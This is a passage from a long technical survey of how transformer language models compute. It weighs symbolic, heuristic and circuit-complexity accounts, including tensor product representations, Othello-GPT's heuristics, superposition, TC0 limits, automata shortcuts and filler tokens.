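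Tensor products also don't guarantee systematic behaviour. McCoy and colleagues cite experiments by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may learn well-structured vectors for the combinations in its training data without learning how to extend the structure to new ones. The formalism therefore explains how a network could be systematic, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why a trained network would have to be.

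### A transformer built from if-then rules

Tensor products can store a structure, but a symbol system also has to operate on it. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed how a transformer could do so. Its Transformer Production Framework compiles programs into weights, as Tracr does, but its programs are production systems, a design from classical AI that several leading theories of human cognition also use. A production system consists of if-then rules called productions. When the symbols in a shared workspace meet a production's condition, the production adds or changes information there.

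The test task was to infer a pattern from one example and apply it to new symbols. The example might turn B C V D E into D E V B C. The V stays in the middle while the strings on either side swap places, so F G V J K L should become J K L V F G. The symbols are meaningless, so a model can't rely on what it has learned about English.

The compiled transformer first parses the prompt by working out the values of several variables for every symbol, such as which part of the prompt the symbol is in and which slot of the pattern (x, V or y) it fills. Each variable has its own portion of the residual stream. Each production, which is an if-then rule, takes up one layer. Queries and keys test the "if" part by finding a position whose variables match, and the value vectors carry out the "then" part by copying information from that position.

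Suppose the model has just written J, the first symbol of its answer.

1. One rule looks in the new string for a symbol that comes right after a J and belongs to the same slot. It finds K and copies it. The same rule then produces L. This is what an induction head does.
2. After L, slot y is complete and that rule no longer applies. Another rule looks at the example's answer to see which slot follows y, finds that it is V, and stores this result.
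3. The next layer uses the stored result. Its rule looks for the start of slot V in the new string and copies the symbol there, which is also V.

The rules in steps 2 and 3 then determine that x comes next and copy F, and the rule in step 1 adds G. Smolensky and colleagues call the move to a new slot considerably more abstract than what an induction head does, because it depends on matching slots rather than matching symbols.

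The compiled network made no errors on 1,000 examples from each of four test sets, including sets with unfamiliar symbols, longer strings and more slots. Three transformers that instead learned the task from scratch answered between 86% and almost 100% of new examples correctly when these resembled the training data, but all three scored below 1% when the strings contained symbols that had appeared in training only in trivial one-symbol prompts. They had learned something tied to particular symbols, which is close to the opposite of a symbolic rule. In autumn 2024 the researchers also tried twelve pretrained language models, all since replaced by newer ones. These did better on strings of random letters, but the best of them, GPT-4, got only 75 of 100 prompts right.

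A construction like this proves that a network made of queries, keys and values can manipulate meaningless symbols by abstract rules. It does not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never denied that a network could implement a symbol system. As Smolensky and colleagues stress, it also does not show what training produces. The same is true of a model compiled with Tracr.

Their network also differs from the transformers people use. Its attention always selects a single position, it has no MLPs, one of its parsing rules looks ahead to later positions, and some of its layers can repeat until nothing changes. Each new position starts with nearly all the variables computed at the previous one, whereas in an ordinary model it starts with only a token. These differences matter most for the proof that the framework can carry out any computation a computer can. The proof relies on repeating a block of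 layers for as long as necessary, which a model with a fixed number of layers can't do.

The construction is more useful as a source of hypotheses. For example, it implies that all the symbols in one slot should share a component somewhere in the residual stream, which researchers can look for in trained models.

### Approximately symbolic

McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, argue for limitivism using evidence from trained networks. They found that tensor product representations could replace the vectors of several networks, including large language models, with little change in behaviour, and that edits to single fillers or roles in one language model had the predicted effect about 90% of the time. They argue that symbols can't be eliminated from the explanation, because the edits usually work, but that the model doesn't implement a symbol system exactly, because then the edits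 would always work.

Their case against eliminativism is the stronger of the two. An edit can fail because the model is only roughly symbolic, or because the researchers approximated the model's vectors imperfectly or assumed the wrong roles. Their further evidence is that a decoder trained to reconstruct sentences from a language model's own vectors did better when given the tensor product versions, as if these were a cleaner form of something the model achieves only approximately. But they don't specify which limit networks are supposed to approach. It could be the limit of more training, larger networks, higher numerical precision or less noise. Until someone specifies this, limitivism is hard to refute, because it is compatible with almost any amount of error.

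This evidence also doesn't establish that transformers are Classical models in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. A Classical model needs representations that have structure and operations that depend on that structure. The edits show that structure affects the output, but not how. Transformers usually contain no tensor product operation, and McCoy and colleagues leave to future work the questions of how transformers build these structures and how later layers use them.

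If networks do deviate from exact symbols, that may be an advantage. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the deviations could let a network combine strict structure with the loose statistical regularities of real language, which purely symbolic systems have handled badly.

### Does behaviour still count as evidence for symbols?

Griffiths, McCoy and colleagues start from the human mind and are more doubtful about symbols. They still use symbols to describe the tasks that minds and networks solve, but argue that behaviour no longer shows that human thought operates on symbols, because neural networks can now also, to a considerable degree, combine familiar elements in new ways, produce new sentences and learn from few examples. For instance, about 67% of the sentences that the 2019 language model GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues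 also note that people are less systematic than the traditional argument assumed. In both people and language models, knowledge of the world interferes with judging whether an argument is logically valid.

Systematic behaviour stops being evidence of symbols in people if neural networks achieve it without symbols. If the networks achieve it by building symbolic structures, the traditional inference from behaviour to symbols survives, because the new examples would also come from systems with symbols inside. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie between implementing symbols and eliminating them, and they call for research on the mechanisms, which McCoy and colleagues have since supplied in part. The two papers still differ in emphasis. Griffiths and colleagues expect neural networks to give a more precise account of mental processes than symbolic models do, while McCoy and colleagues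 give symbols a central role in explaining how the networks themselves work.

### The eliminativist reply

Eliminativists accepted that behaviour often looks as if it follows rules. David Rumelhart, who led the connectionist movement with James McClelland, thought a single process produces both the regular cases and the exceptions. A network that learns English past tenses needs no rule for "walked" and no separate list for "went", because the same connections can produce both. On this view, the rule is our summary of what the network does, and it doesn't cover the exceptions.

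Rumelhart and McClelland argued similarly about recursion, the nesting of phrases inside phrases that symbol systems handle well. They denied that it was essential to human thought, and pointed out that people can barely understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that limited memory explains the difficulty, since people have no trouble with "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which is also recursive. Eliminativists, though, think a theory should predict what people actually do, including where they fail, and that a theory of perfect rules with a separate list of limitations does this only indirectly.

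An eliminativist could treat the findings about transformers the same way, and say that a tensor product describes a model's vectors about as well as a grammar describes speech. McCoy and colleagues analysed only tasks that a simple symbolic program could perform perfectly, so a symbolic description was always likely to fit well. Most uses of language are not tasks of this kind. As Smolensky and colleagues acknowledge, decades of attempts to reduce natural language to rules failed to cover its richness, and transformers write it fluently without anyone supplying the rules.

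But a mere summary of behaviour would not tell an experimenter how to change a model's internal vectors so that "clever" describes the spy instead of the poet. So some symbolic structure seems to be part of the mechanism, at least on simple, regular tasks. Nobody has yet shown how much a model uses this structure when it writes ordinary prose.

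## The view that transformers combine many shallow heuristics

On the heuristics view, training produces an enormous number of narrow rules, so it is a mistake to look for a single procedure behind each of a model's abilities.

The most general statement of this view is the LessWrong post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function learned from the training data, such as a logical test or a lookup. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. "All there is" means that this is a useful model of everything a neural network computes. The post allows that language models search or plan, but argues that they do so with heuristics, and that they handle new inputs by combining heuristics in new ways. The full title also says that a bag of heuristics is "all you need", meaning that learning more heuristics, and how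 to combine them, would be enough for human-level AI and beyond. The author is less confident about this second claim.

A 2026 LessWrong post gives a more specific version of this view, comparing a language model to a giant lookup table that contains small subnetworks instead of stored answers. Each subnetwork is shallow, because a forward pass has limited depth, and one subnetwork's output can be another's input. Because subnetworks share neurons, the model can hold many more of them than it has neurons. Something has to select the right subnetworks for a problem, and the post infers that this selection must also be a shallow, parallel computation. Its author thinks this fits an informal impression that models that get stuck often try one strategy after another and less often use the details of a failure to design a new one.

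### Rules for a board game

The most detailed evidence comes from Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on random legal games of Othello to predict legal moves. The network is never given the board, but linear probes can read the state of each square from its activations, and editing those activations changes which moves it predicts. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) investigated how the network computes the board state.

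Under one rule it found, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably now belong to that player. The rule does not account for who owned B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong. When it is wrong, the network takes more layers to reach the correct state, as other rules outweigh the mistake.

The network also has neurons that detect legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of pieces that make a move legal, and neurons in three middle layers identified about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Switching off such neurons lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average in layers 3 to 6. In the last layer it raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons suppress moves that earlier layers promote. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because corner squares are rarely playable early on.

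The researchers could not rule out that the network also runs a compact algorithm. But about one in 10,000 of the network's predictions is an illegal move, a mistake a simple Othello program would never make.

Large language models also show signs of combining heuristics. In the talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Yonatan Belinkov, who worked on the arithmetic study by Nikankin and colleagues, describes the study's bag of heuristics as between memorization and generalization. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that a combination of rules about numbers and rules about units explained models' answers better than the alternatives it considered. It notes that the models might also be doing exact computation.

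A model may also use different mechanisms for variants of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 32 variants of four tasks, including arithmetic and completing sequences, and looked for the subnetwork behind each variant in three models. In fewer than half of the 136 pairs tested, a subnetwork found on one variant also accounted for the model's behaviour on the others. We would expect this if models combined many heuristics, but the subnetworks for two variants could also share the part that finds the answer and differ only in the parts that process the wording.

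### Why training might favour partial rules

One argument for expecting heuristics compares gradient descent with evolution. Evolution keeps random changes that help over an animal's whole lifetime, so every use of a general ability counts towards whether it is kept. Gradient descent computes how to adjust every weight to reduce the error on each training example, then averages these adjustments. A rule that helps with a few examples reduces the error immediately, but a general procedure may not reduce it until several of its parts are in place, so there may be no series of small improvements that leads to it.

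However, the averaging also works against narrow rules. A change that helps with thousands of examples gets support from all of them, while a narrow rule gets support only from the few it covers. Some networks replace memorized answers with a general solution late in training, which is called grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* notes that the network usually becomes simpler, by several measures, when this happens. The argument from gradient descent may therefore be a better guide to what networks learn first than to what they end up with.

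### How rules can share neurons

A network needs room for all these rules. Suppose it represents each feature, a property of the input such as "this text is in French", as its own direction in the residual stream. GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 dimensions, so at most 12,288 directions can be at right angles to one another, but vastly more can be almost at right angles. Using these directions to represent more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

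*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active together, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, they stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active, its neighbour reads cos 72°, or about 0.31, when it should read 0. A network can remove this false signal by subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero. A feature that is active on its own then reads 0.69 instead of 1, which is still easy to distinguish from 0. But if both of a feature's neighbours are active, the false signal is 0.62, and subtracting 0.31 removes only half of it. So superposition only works well when few features are active at once.

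*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network can also compute with features stored this way. The basic task is to find the logical AND of every pair of features, for example whether a text is in French and mentions a bridge. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair. If the two features, a and b, are each 0 or 1, the neuron computes max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both are 1. With 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

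Hänni and colleagues use far fewer neurons. They connect each neuron to a random selection of features and subtract 1 from the sum of those features, so that the neuron is active only if at least two of them are. To find out whether a text is in French and mentions a bridge, they average the activations of all the neurons connected to both features.

Suppose there are 20 such neurons. If both features are active, all 20 neurons are active and their average is at least 1. If the text is in French and mentions a dog but no bridge, only neurons that are also connected to "dog" become active. If there is one of these, the average is 0.05 instead of 0. Each neuron contributes to many ANDs.

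If the features arrive in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, so 100 times as many features require about 10 times as many neurons. Halving the error requires about four times as many neurons.

Over several layers, small errors can add up until the results are useless. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the computing layers with layers that remove noise. They argue that a network of MLP layers, each d neurons wide, can then imitate a Boolean circuit with about d^1.5 gates per layer, as long as few gates are active at a time. With 10,000 neurons per layer, that is about a million gates per layer. The network needs two layers for each layer of the circuit.

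These estimates leave out logarithmic factors, which can be huge. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that one such factor is about 25 billion for a million features, even when the input features are not in superposition. The results describe how the resources needed grow in very large networks, and can't be used to work out how many rules fit into a real one.

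### How much computation fits

One commenter objected that the 2026 post wildly overestimates how much a network can compute in superposition, because the rules must fit in the weights, not just the neurons. Mathematical results largely support this objection. Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) that, for a broad class of problems, computing m features in superposition takes at least on the order of m log m parameters. A layer can store exponentially many features, but a network with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can compute at most about as many new features as a layer has weights.

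This limit applies to a network design that must be able to compute any selection from a large family of functions. A particular selection, such as all pairwise ANDs, can require less. But the rules a language model needs are probably closer to an arbitrary selection, since languages and facts about the world have many irregularities.

*Circuits in Superposition*, a post from Apollo Research, extended the theory from logic gates to whole subnetworks and concluded that the number of subnetworks that fit in a network depends on their total parameter count. In *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025), Linsefors and Bushnaq reported that the first post had miscalculated the error for networks with several layers, and they proposed a new construction. In this construction, each subnetwork can use only a small fraction of the neurons, and the main source of error is signals that leak from active subnetworks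 into idle ones.

The 2026 post includes a guess that a trillion-parameter model contains fewer than a quadrillion subnetworks. With a quadrillion, each subnetwork would have only a thousandth of a parameter. If the number of parameters limits the number of subnetworks, there must be far fewer than a trillion, though there could still be billions of small rules.

It is also uncertain whether training produces anything like these constructions. Shi and colleagues review a series of experiments on this question. In the first, a network with 50 neurons learned to compute 100 simple functions, and its error was lower than if it had computed 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. Later work traced this advantage to an unintended feature of the task. Once researchers removed that feature, a network trained in the usual way computed half the functions and ignored the others. The network shared its neurons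 among all 100 functions only when training penalized large errors more heavily.

Finding a heuristic by probing a model also doesn't show that the model learned it. Hänni and colleagues proved that a probe can read off the AND of any two features from a sufficiently wide network with random weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found that a toy model developed much the same pattern of readouts even when its first layer was fixed at random values during training.

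### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Superposition explains how a network could hold many separate rules, but not why it would have several for the same thing. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that conventional training tends to produce such duplication. They call a representation fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces, so that a model might count bricks and apples in different ways. They call it entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the trees in the background. They compare these representations to badly written software, full of special cases and copied code.

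Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is a pair of small networks that draw visually identical pictures of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's response to every possible input. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. They trained the second, which has the same architecture, to copy the first one's picture using gradient descent.

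The two networks are very different inside. The researchers drew each neuron's activity across all the pixels as an image. In the bred network, these images become symmetric in early layers and stay that way, and some neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes or mouth. Changing a single weight can alter the size of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the images become symmetric only in the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways.

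Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning explains much of the difference. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, so later features built on that symmetry. Gradient descent instead trained a network on the finished picture from the start. A language model is likewise trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and may develop separate arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to use. In an earlier study, Picbreeder's own algorithm also produced bloated networks when given a fixed image to reproduce, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target matters more than using gradient descent.

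The skull experiment shows that different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour, but it is weak evidence about transformers. The trained network had to reproduce only one picture and saw every pixel of it, so learning that skulls are symmetric would not have helped it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might lead a network to a unified representation, but they leave the question open.

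Kumar and colleagues' examples from language models are suggestive at best. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but always got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025 GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed when asked to do the same with the words of a sentence. The two tasks are not quite equivalent, because replacing words can make a sentence ungrammatical. Kumar and colleagues argue that later models may stop making such errors and still have fractured internal representations. That is possible, but it means that good behaviour can't count against the hypothesis, and only studying the models' internals could settle the matter.

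### Matching fragments from training

In an influential earlier paper, *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) studied problems that take several steps, such as multiplying large numbers and solving logic puzzles. They drew each solution as a graph that links each intermediate result to the results it depends on. They then counted how often the whole chain of steps leading to each intermediate result appeared in the training data.

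These chains appeared in the training data much more often for problems the model got right than for problems it got wrong. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models may have succeeded by matching and combining fragments they had seen, without learning the general method. A model that had learned to multiply should not depend so heavily on having seen the particular steps. But the finding is a correlation, and a model that runs a general but error-prone procedure might also make fewer mistakes on familiar steps.

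The failures were in models from 2023. Current models solve far longer and harder multi-step problems, usually by writing out a chain of thought, and can run code when they need exact arithmetic. The failures were therefore not a fixed limit on what transformers can do. This improvement does not show whether matching fragments explained the older models' failures, or how much current models still match fragments within a single forward pass.

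### When a set of heuristics becomes an algorithm

The bag-of-heuristics post admits that some versions of its thesis are unfalsifiable, because a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce any behaviour. Its definition is also very broad. It could cover a computer processor, which runs algorithms but is built from logic gates that each compute a simple local function.

A discussion under the post shows how the same behavior can be described as either heuristics or an algorithm. It concerns experiments in which GPT-4 decoded messages whose letters had all been shifted along the alphabet by the same amount. The model did especially well with shifts of 13, by far the most common in online text, as one would expect if it relied on familiar cases. But it also tended to do better with small shifts than with large ones, as if it moved one letter at a time and sometimes made mistakes. A commenter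 took this as evidence of a general procedure. The post's author replied that a heuristic for moving one letter forward, combined with a limited ability to repeat it, would produce the same pattern, and accepted that this might count as an algorithm.

In a related objection, commenters on the 2026 post argued that a long chain of shallow subnetworks can amount to general reasoning if each subnetwork's output determines which one runs next, especially with a chain of thought. They also suggested that human thinking may depend on crude mechanisms that achieve a lot together. The post's author agreed that chains of thought complicate the question.

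A comment on the Othello report offers a more precise criterion. It suggests that a set of local tests forms an algorithm if one short description generates the right tests for every input length. For example, a Boolean circuit can add two binary numbers in a few parallel steps. A column receives a carry if some column to its right contains two 1s and every column in between contains at least one. The circuit checks all these possibilities at once, so its gates look like unrelated local tests when examined one by one. Longer numbers require a larger circuit with more tests, but the same short description generates the tests for every length.

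By this criterion, the 1,036 patterns in Othello are more than a bag of heuristics, because one sentence describes them all: a move to a square is legal if a straight line of the opponent's pieces runs from that square to one of the player's own. The rules for working out who owns each square fit the criterion less well, since at least some of them are only roughly right. Even where a short description exists, the network may have learned each case separately. Correcting its rule for one corner would then leave its rules for the other three unchanged, whereas correcting a single general rule would change how a program handles every case.

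Othello-GPT may rely on heuristics more because of its limited depth than because training favors them. The obvious method updates the board after every move, which can take 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't feed a finished board from one position back into the early layers at the next. Another commenter on the report tried to think of a more systematic method that would fit these constraints and did not find one that was clearly feasible.

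## What a fixed number of layers can compute

Every transformer with a fixed number of layers faces a limit like Othello-GPT's, and this limit is used to support the heuristics view. How strongly it supports that view depends on which problems a fixed number of layers can solve, which can be described fairly precisely using complexity theory.

### A forward pass as a Boolean circuit

A computer stores every number in a transformer as a string of bits. Each operation on those numbers, such as a multiplication or the maximum in an MLP, turns some bits into others, so a network of logic gates can perform it. If we replace every operation in a forward pass with gates and wire them together in order, we get one large Boolean circuit whose inputs are the bits of the prompt.

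A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many of them a signal must pass through, one after another, on the longest route to the output. A longer prompt makes the circuit larger, because each layer has more positions to process and more pairs of positions to compare. But a layer handles all positions in parallel, so the depth depends on the number of layers, not the length of the prompt.

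A single circuit accepts inputs of only one length. Theorists therefore study circuit families, which contain one circuit for each input length n, and say that a family has constant depth if the same depth is enough for every n. They usually require that a simple program can write out the circuit for any n. Without this rule, someone could build the right answers into each circuit separately, and the family could solve problems that no computer program can solve.

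The three relevant classes of problems are all defined using only circuits of polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve using NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs.
- TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 allows only NOT gates and AND and OR gates with two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of n.

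TC0 circuits can compute parity (whether the number of 1s in a string is odd), but AC0 circuits can't. The difference is that TC0 circuits have majority gates, which can be used to test whether at least k inputs are 1, for any k. In a string of five bits, the number of 1s is odd if it is 1, 3 or 5. A first layer of gates tests for "at least 1", "at most 1", "at least 3" and so on. A second layer combines these results into "exactly 1", "exactly 3" and "exactly 5", and a third checks whether any of those is true. A string of 1,000 bits needs more gates but still only three layers.

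Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because two-input gates can count n bits in logarithmic depth. Most theorists believe that NC1 also contains problems that are not in TC0, but no one has proved it.

### Why the limit is TC0

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that TC0 circuits can simulate a transformer's forward pass if the number of layers is fixed and the values computed at each position take up at most c log n bits, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. The logarithm is a natural choice because it takes about log₂ n bits to identify one of n positions, or 11 bits for the 2,048 positions that GPT-3 could handle. The values at one position can then identify any other position but can't store the whole text. Earlier papers proved that transformers can carry out any computation a computer can, but they assumed numbers of unlimited precision.

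The proof starts from the fact that c log n bits can take only nᶜ values. A circuit can therefore compute any function of these bits with a lookup table that has one gate for each value. The table has polynomial size and depth 3, whatever the function is. One transformer layer then takes five steps.

1. For every pair of positions, a table computes how strongly one attends to the other, before softmax divides by the total.
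2. At each position, a threshold circuit adds up these n numbers to get the total.
3. Tables divide each number by the total and multiply the result by the corresponding vector.
4. A threshold circuit adds up the n weighted vectors, which gives the head's output.
5. A table applies the MLP and the rest of the layer.

Steps 1, 3 and 5 each have a depth of 3. Steps 2 and 4 add n numbers, which AND, OR and NOT gates can't do at constant depth but threshold gates can. If s is the depth of the adding circuit, a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth

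3 + (9 + 2s)L

where the first 3 is for the embedding. For GPT-3's 96 layers this comes to 867 + 192s, however long the prompt is.

The tables are a device for the proof and don't resemble anything in a real network. GPT-3 uses a vector of 12,288 numbers at each position, so at 16 bits per number, a table of all possible vectors would need 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ rows. The table size still counts as polynomial because the exponent c doesn't depend on n. A circuit that did the arithmetic directly could be far smaller.

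What a transformer can compute also depends on the precision assumed. Most theorists use logarithmic precision, in which the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (August 2026), explains that if the number of bits instead stays fixed as the text grows, a transformer can compute only functions in AC0, partly because a head can no longer spread its attention evenly over a long text. Real models use a fixed number of bits but also have a maximum input length, so neither assumption fits them exactly.

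Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the limit is a consequence of parallelism. Transformers process all positions at once, which makes it practical to train them on enormous amounts of text. Any equally parallel architecture would probably have similar limits.

### What is inside TC0 and what is probably outside

TC0 contains most everyday arithmetic. The circuit from the previous section that finds all the carries at once uses only AND, OR and NOT gates, so adding two numbers is even in AC0. A circuit can multiply two numbers by adding shifted copies of one of them, and threshold gates can add many numbers at constant depth. Sorting is also in TC0, because threshold gates can do the counting that the RASP sorting program relies on.

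The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it does not show that an ordinary transformer can solve every problem in TC0, or that training would find the solution. Addition and parity are both in TC0, but Zhou and colleagues' transformers failed to generalize to longer inputs on either.

The standard example of a problem that is probably outside TC0 is composing a long sequence of permutations of five objects. Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row, and each instruction in a list rearranges them in one of the 120 possible ways. The task is to work out the final order. The order of the instructions matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough. For example, one instruction might swap the first two cups and another might move the first cup to the end. Swapping first turns ABCDE into BACDE and then ACDEB, while moving first turns it into BCDEA and then CBDEA.

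With 64 instructions, the obvious method is to combine the first two into a single rearrangement, combine the result with the third, and so on. This takes 63 steps, and each step has to wait for the one before. But we can also combine the instructions in pairs. "Swap the first two, then move the first to the end" is itself one rearrangement, the one that turns ABCDE into ACDEB, and we can work it out without knowing what came earlier in the list. In the first round we combine the first instruction with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. The number of rearrangements then falls by half in each round:

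64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

This takes only six rounds. It still requires 63 combinations, but no result depends on a chain of more than six. A list of 1,024 instructions takes 10 rounds, and a list of a million takes 20. Each combination is a lookup in a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries.

The problem is in NC1 because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length. It would be in TC0 only if some method kept the depth constant for lists of any length. Combining more instructions at a time doesn't achieve this, because the table grows too quickly. A table for three at a time needs about 1.7 million entries, and a table for all 64 at once needs about 10¹³³.

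Nobody has found a better method, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that every problem in NC1 can be translated into the problem of composing permutations of five objects. If TC0 circuits could solve that problem, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

So the claim that a fixed number of layers can't solve this problem at every length rests on the unproved belief that TC0 and NC1 differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that no one has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. They add that proving limits on transformers directly may not be much easier, because such proofs for transformers without a mask would imply new limits on certain constant-depth circuits, which would itself be a breakthrough.

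AI systems have recently settled many old questions in this field, but apparently not whether TC0 and NC1 differ. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results as of October, includes 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science, none of which separates the two classes. A result from November is also far from a separation. According to WATTBA's *AI-bewijs van OpenAI bevat mogelijk ongemerkt antwoord op vraag uit de jaren* (2026), a step in one of OpenAI's proofs implies that checking a list for duplicates takes a number of gates that grows slightly faster than the list. This is the first such bound for ordinary circuits on a problem of this kind. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require showing that, for some problem in NC1, no polynomial number of threshold gates is enough at constant depth.

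### Shortcuts through long computations

Combining steps in pairs also works for finite automata, as Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. Each symbol an automaton reads determines which new state it enters from each old one. The effects of two consecutive symbols can therefore be combined into a single rule of the same kind, and a transformer can keep combining these rules in pairs. For an input of T symbols, this takes a number of layers proportional to log T instead of T. Liu and colleagues call any solution with fewer sequential steps than the automaton a shortcut, by which they don't mean that it is wrong or relies on misleading clues.

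Many automata have even shorter shortcuts. Liu and colleagues describe a car on a circular road with four stations, numbered 0 to 3. The instruction D drives it to the next station in the direction it is facing, and U turns it around. Suppose the car starts at station 0, facing forward, and receives the instructions

D D D U D D U U D

Following them one by one takes nine steps, but two rounds of counting give the same answer.

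1. For each D, count the U's that come before it. If the number is even, the car is facing forward and the D counts as +1. If the number is odd, it counts as −1.
2. Add up the D's: +1 +1 +1 −1 −1 −1 = 0. The car is back at station 0. There are three U's in total, so it is facing backward.

A sequence of a million instructions would take the same two rounds. An attention head that gives equal weight to all earlier positions can do the counting, and an MLP can then compute the remainder.

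The car is an example of a general pattern. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem shows how to break automata down into simpler parts. For a large class called solvable automata, each part is either a counter that starts again after reaching a fixed number or a memory unit that stores a value until a new one replaces it. A head can implement a counter by attending equally to everything, and a memory unit by attending only to the last symbol that changed the stored value. The number of layers then depends on how many states the automaton has, but not on the length of the input.

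A transformer with a constant number of layers can track four cups through a list of any length, because the permutations of four or fewer objects form a solvable automaton. Five is the smallest number of cups for which the automaton is not solvable, so this approach no longer works.

These results describe what transformers could compute with suitable weights. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata, ordinary training did find shortcuts, but they were brittle on inputs unlike those in training. One layer is enough to implement the memory unit, a flip-flop, but Huang and colleagues' transformers failed on it when strings were longer than those in training.

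### How many layers are enough

If the permutation problem needs more layers as the list gets longer, the practical question is how many more. Liu and colleagues' construction for the general case relied on simplifications, including a transformer without a residual stream. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved a similar result for a more realistic design. For any regular language, there is a transformer with

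4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers that recognizes it on strings of length n, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Tracking five cups is a problem of this type. Each round of pairing takes four layers, partly because the network has to erase old results from the residual stream. For 64 instructions the formula gives 29 layers.

The formula also gives the length of input that a given number of layers can handle. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for about 107 symbols and 80 layers for about 440,000. By the same calculation, GPT-3's 96 layers would be enough for about seven million, thousands of times more than fit in its context.

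They found a similar relationship for graph connectivity, the question of whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. A transformer with 32 layers can answer it for networks of up to 128 points, and one with 80 layers for up to 2.1 billion, if the input includes many blank tokens. This problem is also thought to be outside TC0, and it resembles reasoning in which each conclusion leads to the next.

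Making the layers wider helps much less. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 even if the length of its vectors grows polynomially with the length of the input.

To test the theory, they trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on the 60 even permutations of five objects, which form the smallest non-solvable group. For each number of layers, they recorded the longest sequence that the best training run handled with at least 95% accuracy. Each doubling of this length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. On their fitted line, 6 layers can handle about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 310. The construction would need 25 and 41 layers for these lengths, so the trained networks needed fewer, although their number of layers grew slightly faster with length. This doesn't show that the networks combined permutations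 in pairs, since the number of layers other methods need could grow at a similar rate.

### What filler tokens add

A model can also get more room to compute without new layers. The simplest way is to pad the input with meaningless tokens such as "...". Each of these tokens has its own vector in every layer, where the network can store intermediate results.

Padding the input with filler tokens lets a transformer do more computation in parallel without adding layers. An ordinary attention layer compares every pair of tokens, so it makes about n² comparisons on a text of n tokens. A problem that requires checking every group of three tokens needs about n³ checks, which may be too many for a fixed number of layers. With n³ filler tokens, each can check one group.

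*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) shows how a padded transformer can simulate a Boolean circuit. Each filler token stands for one gate or one wire, and two transformer layers simulate one layer of gates. In the first, each wire token copies the value of the gate its wire comes from. In the second, each gate token adds up the values on its incoming wires, and the MLP compares the sum with the gate's threshold.

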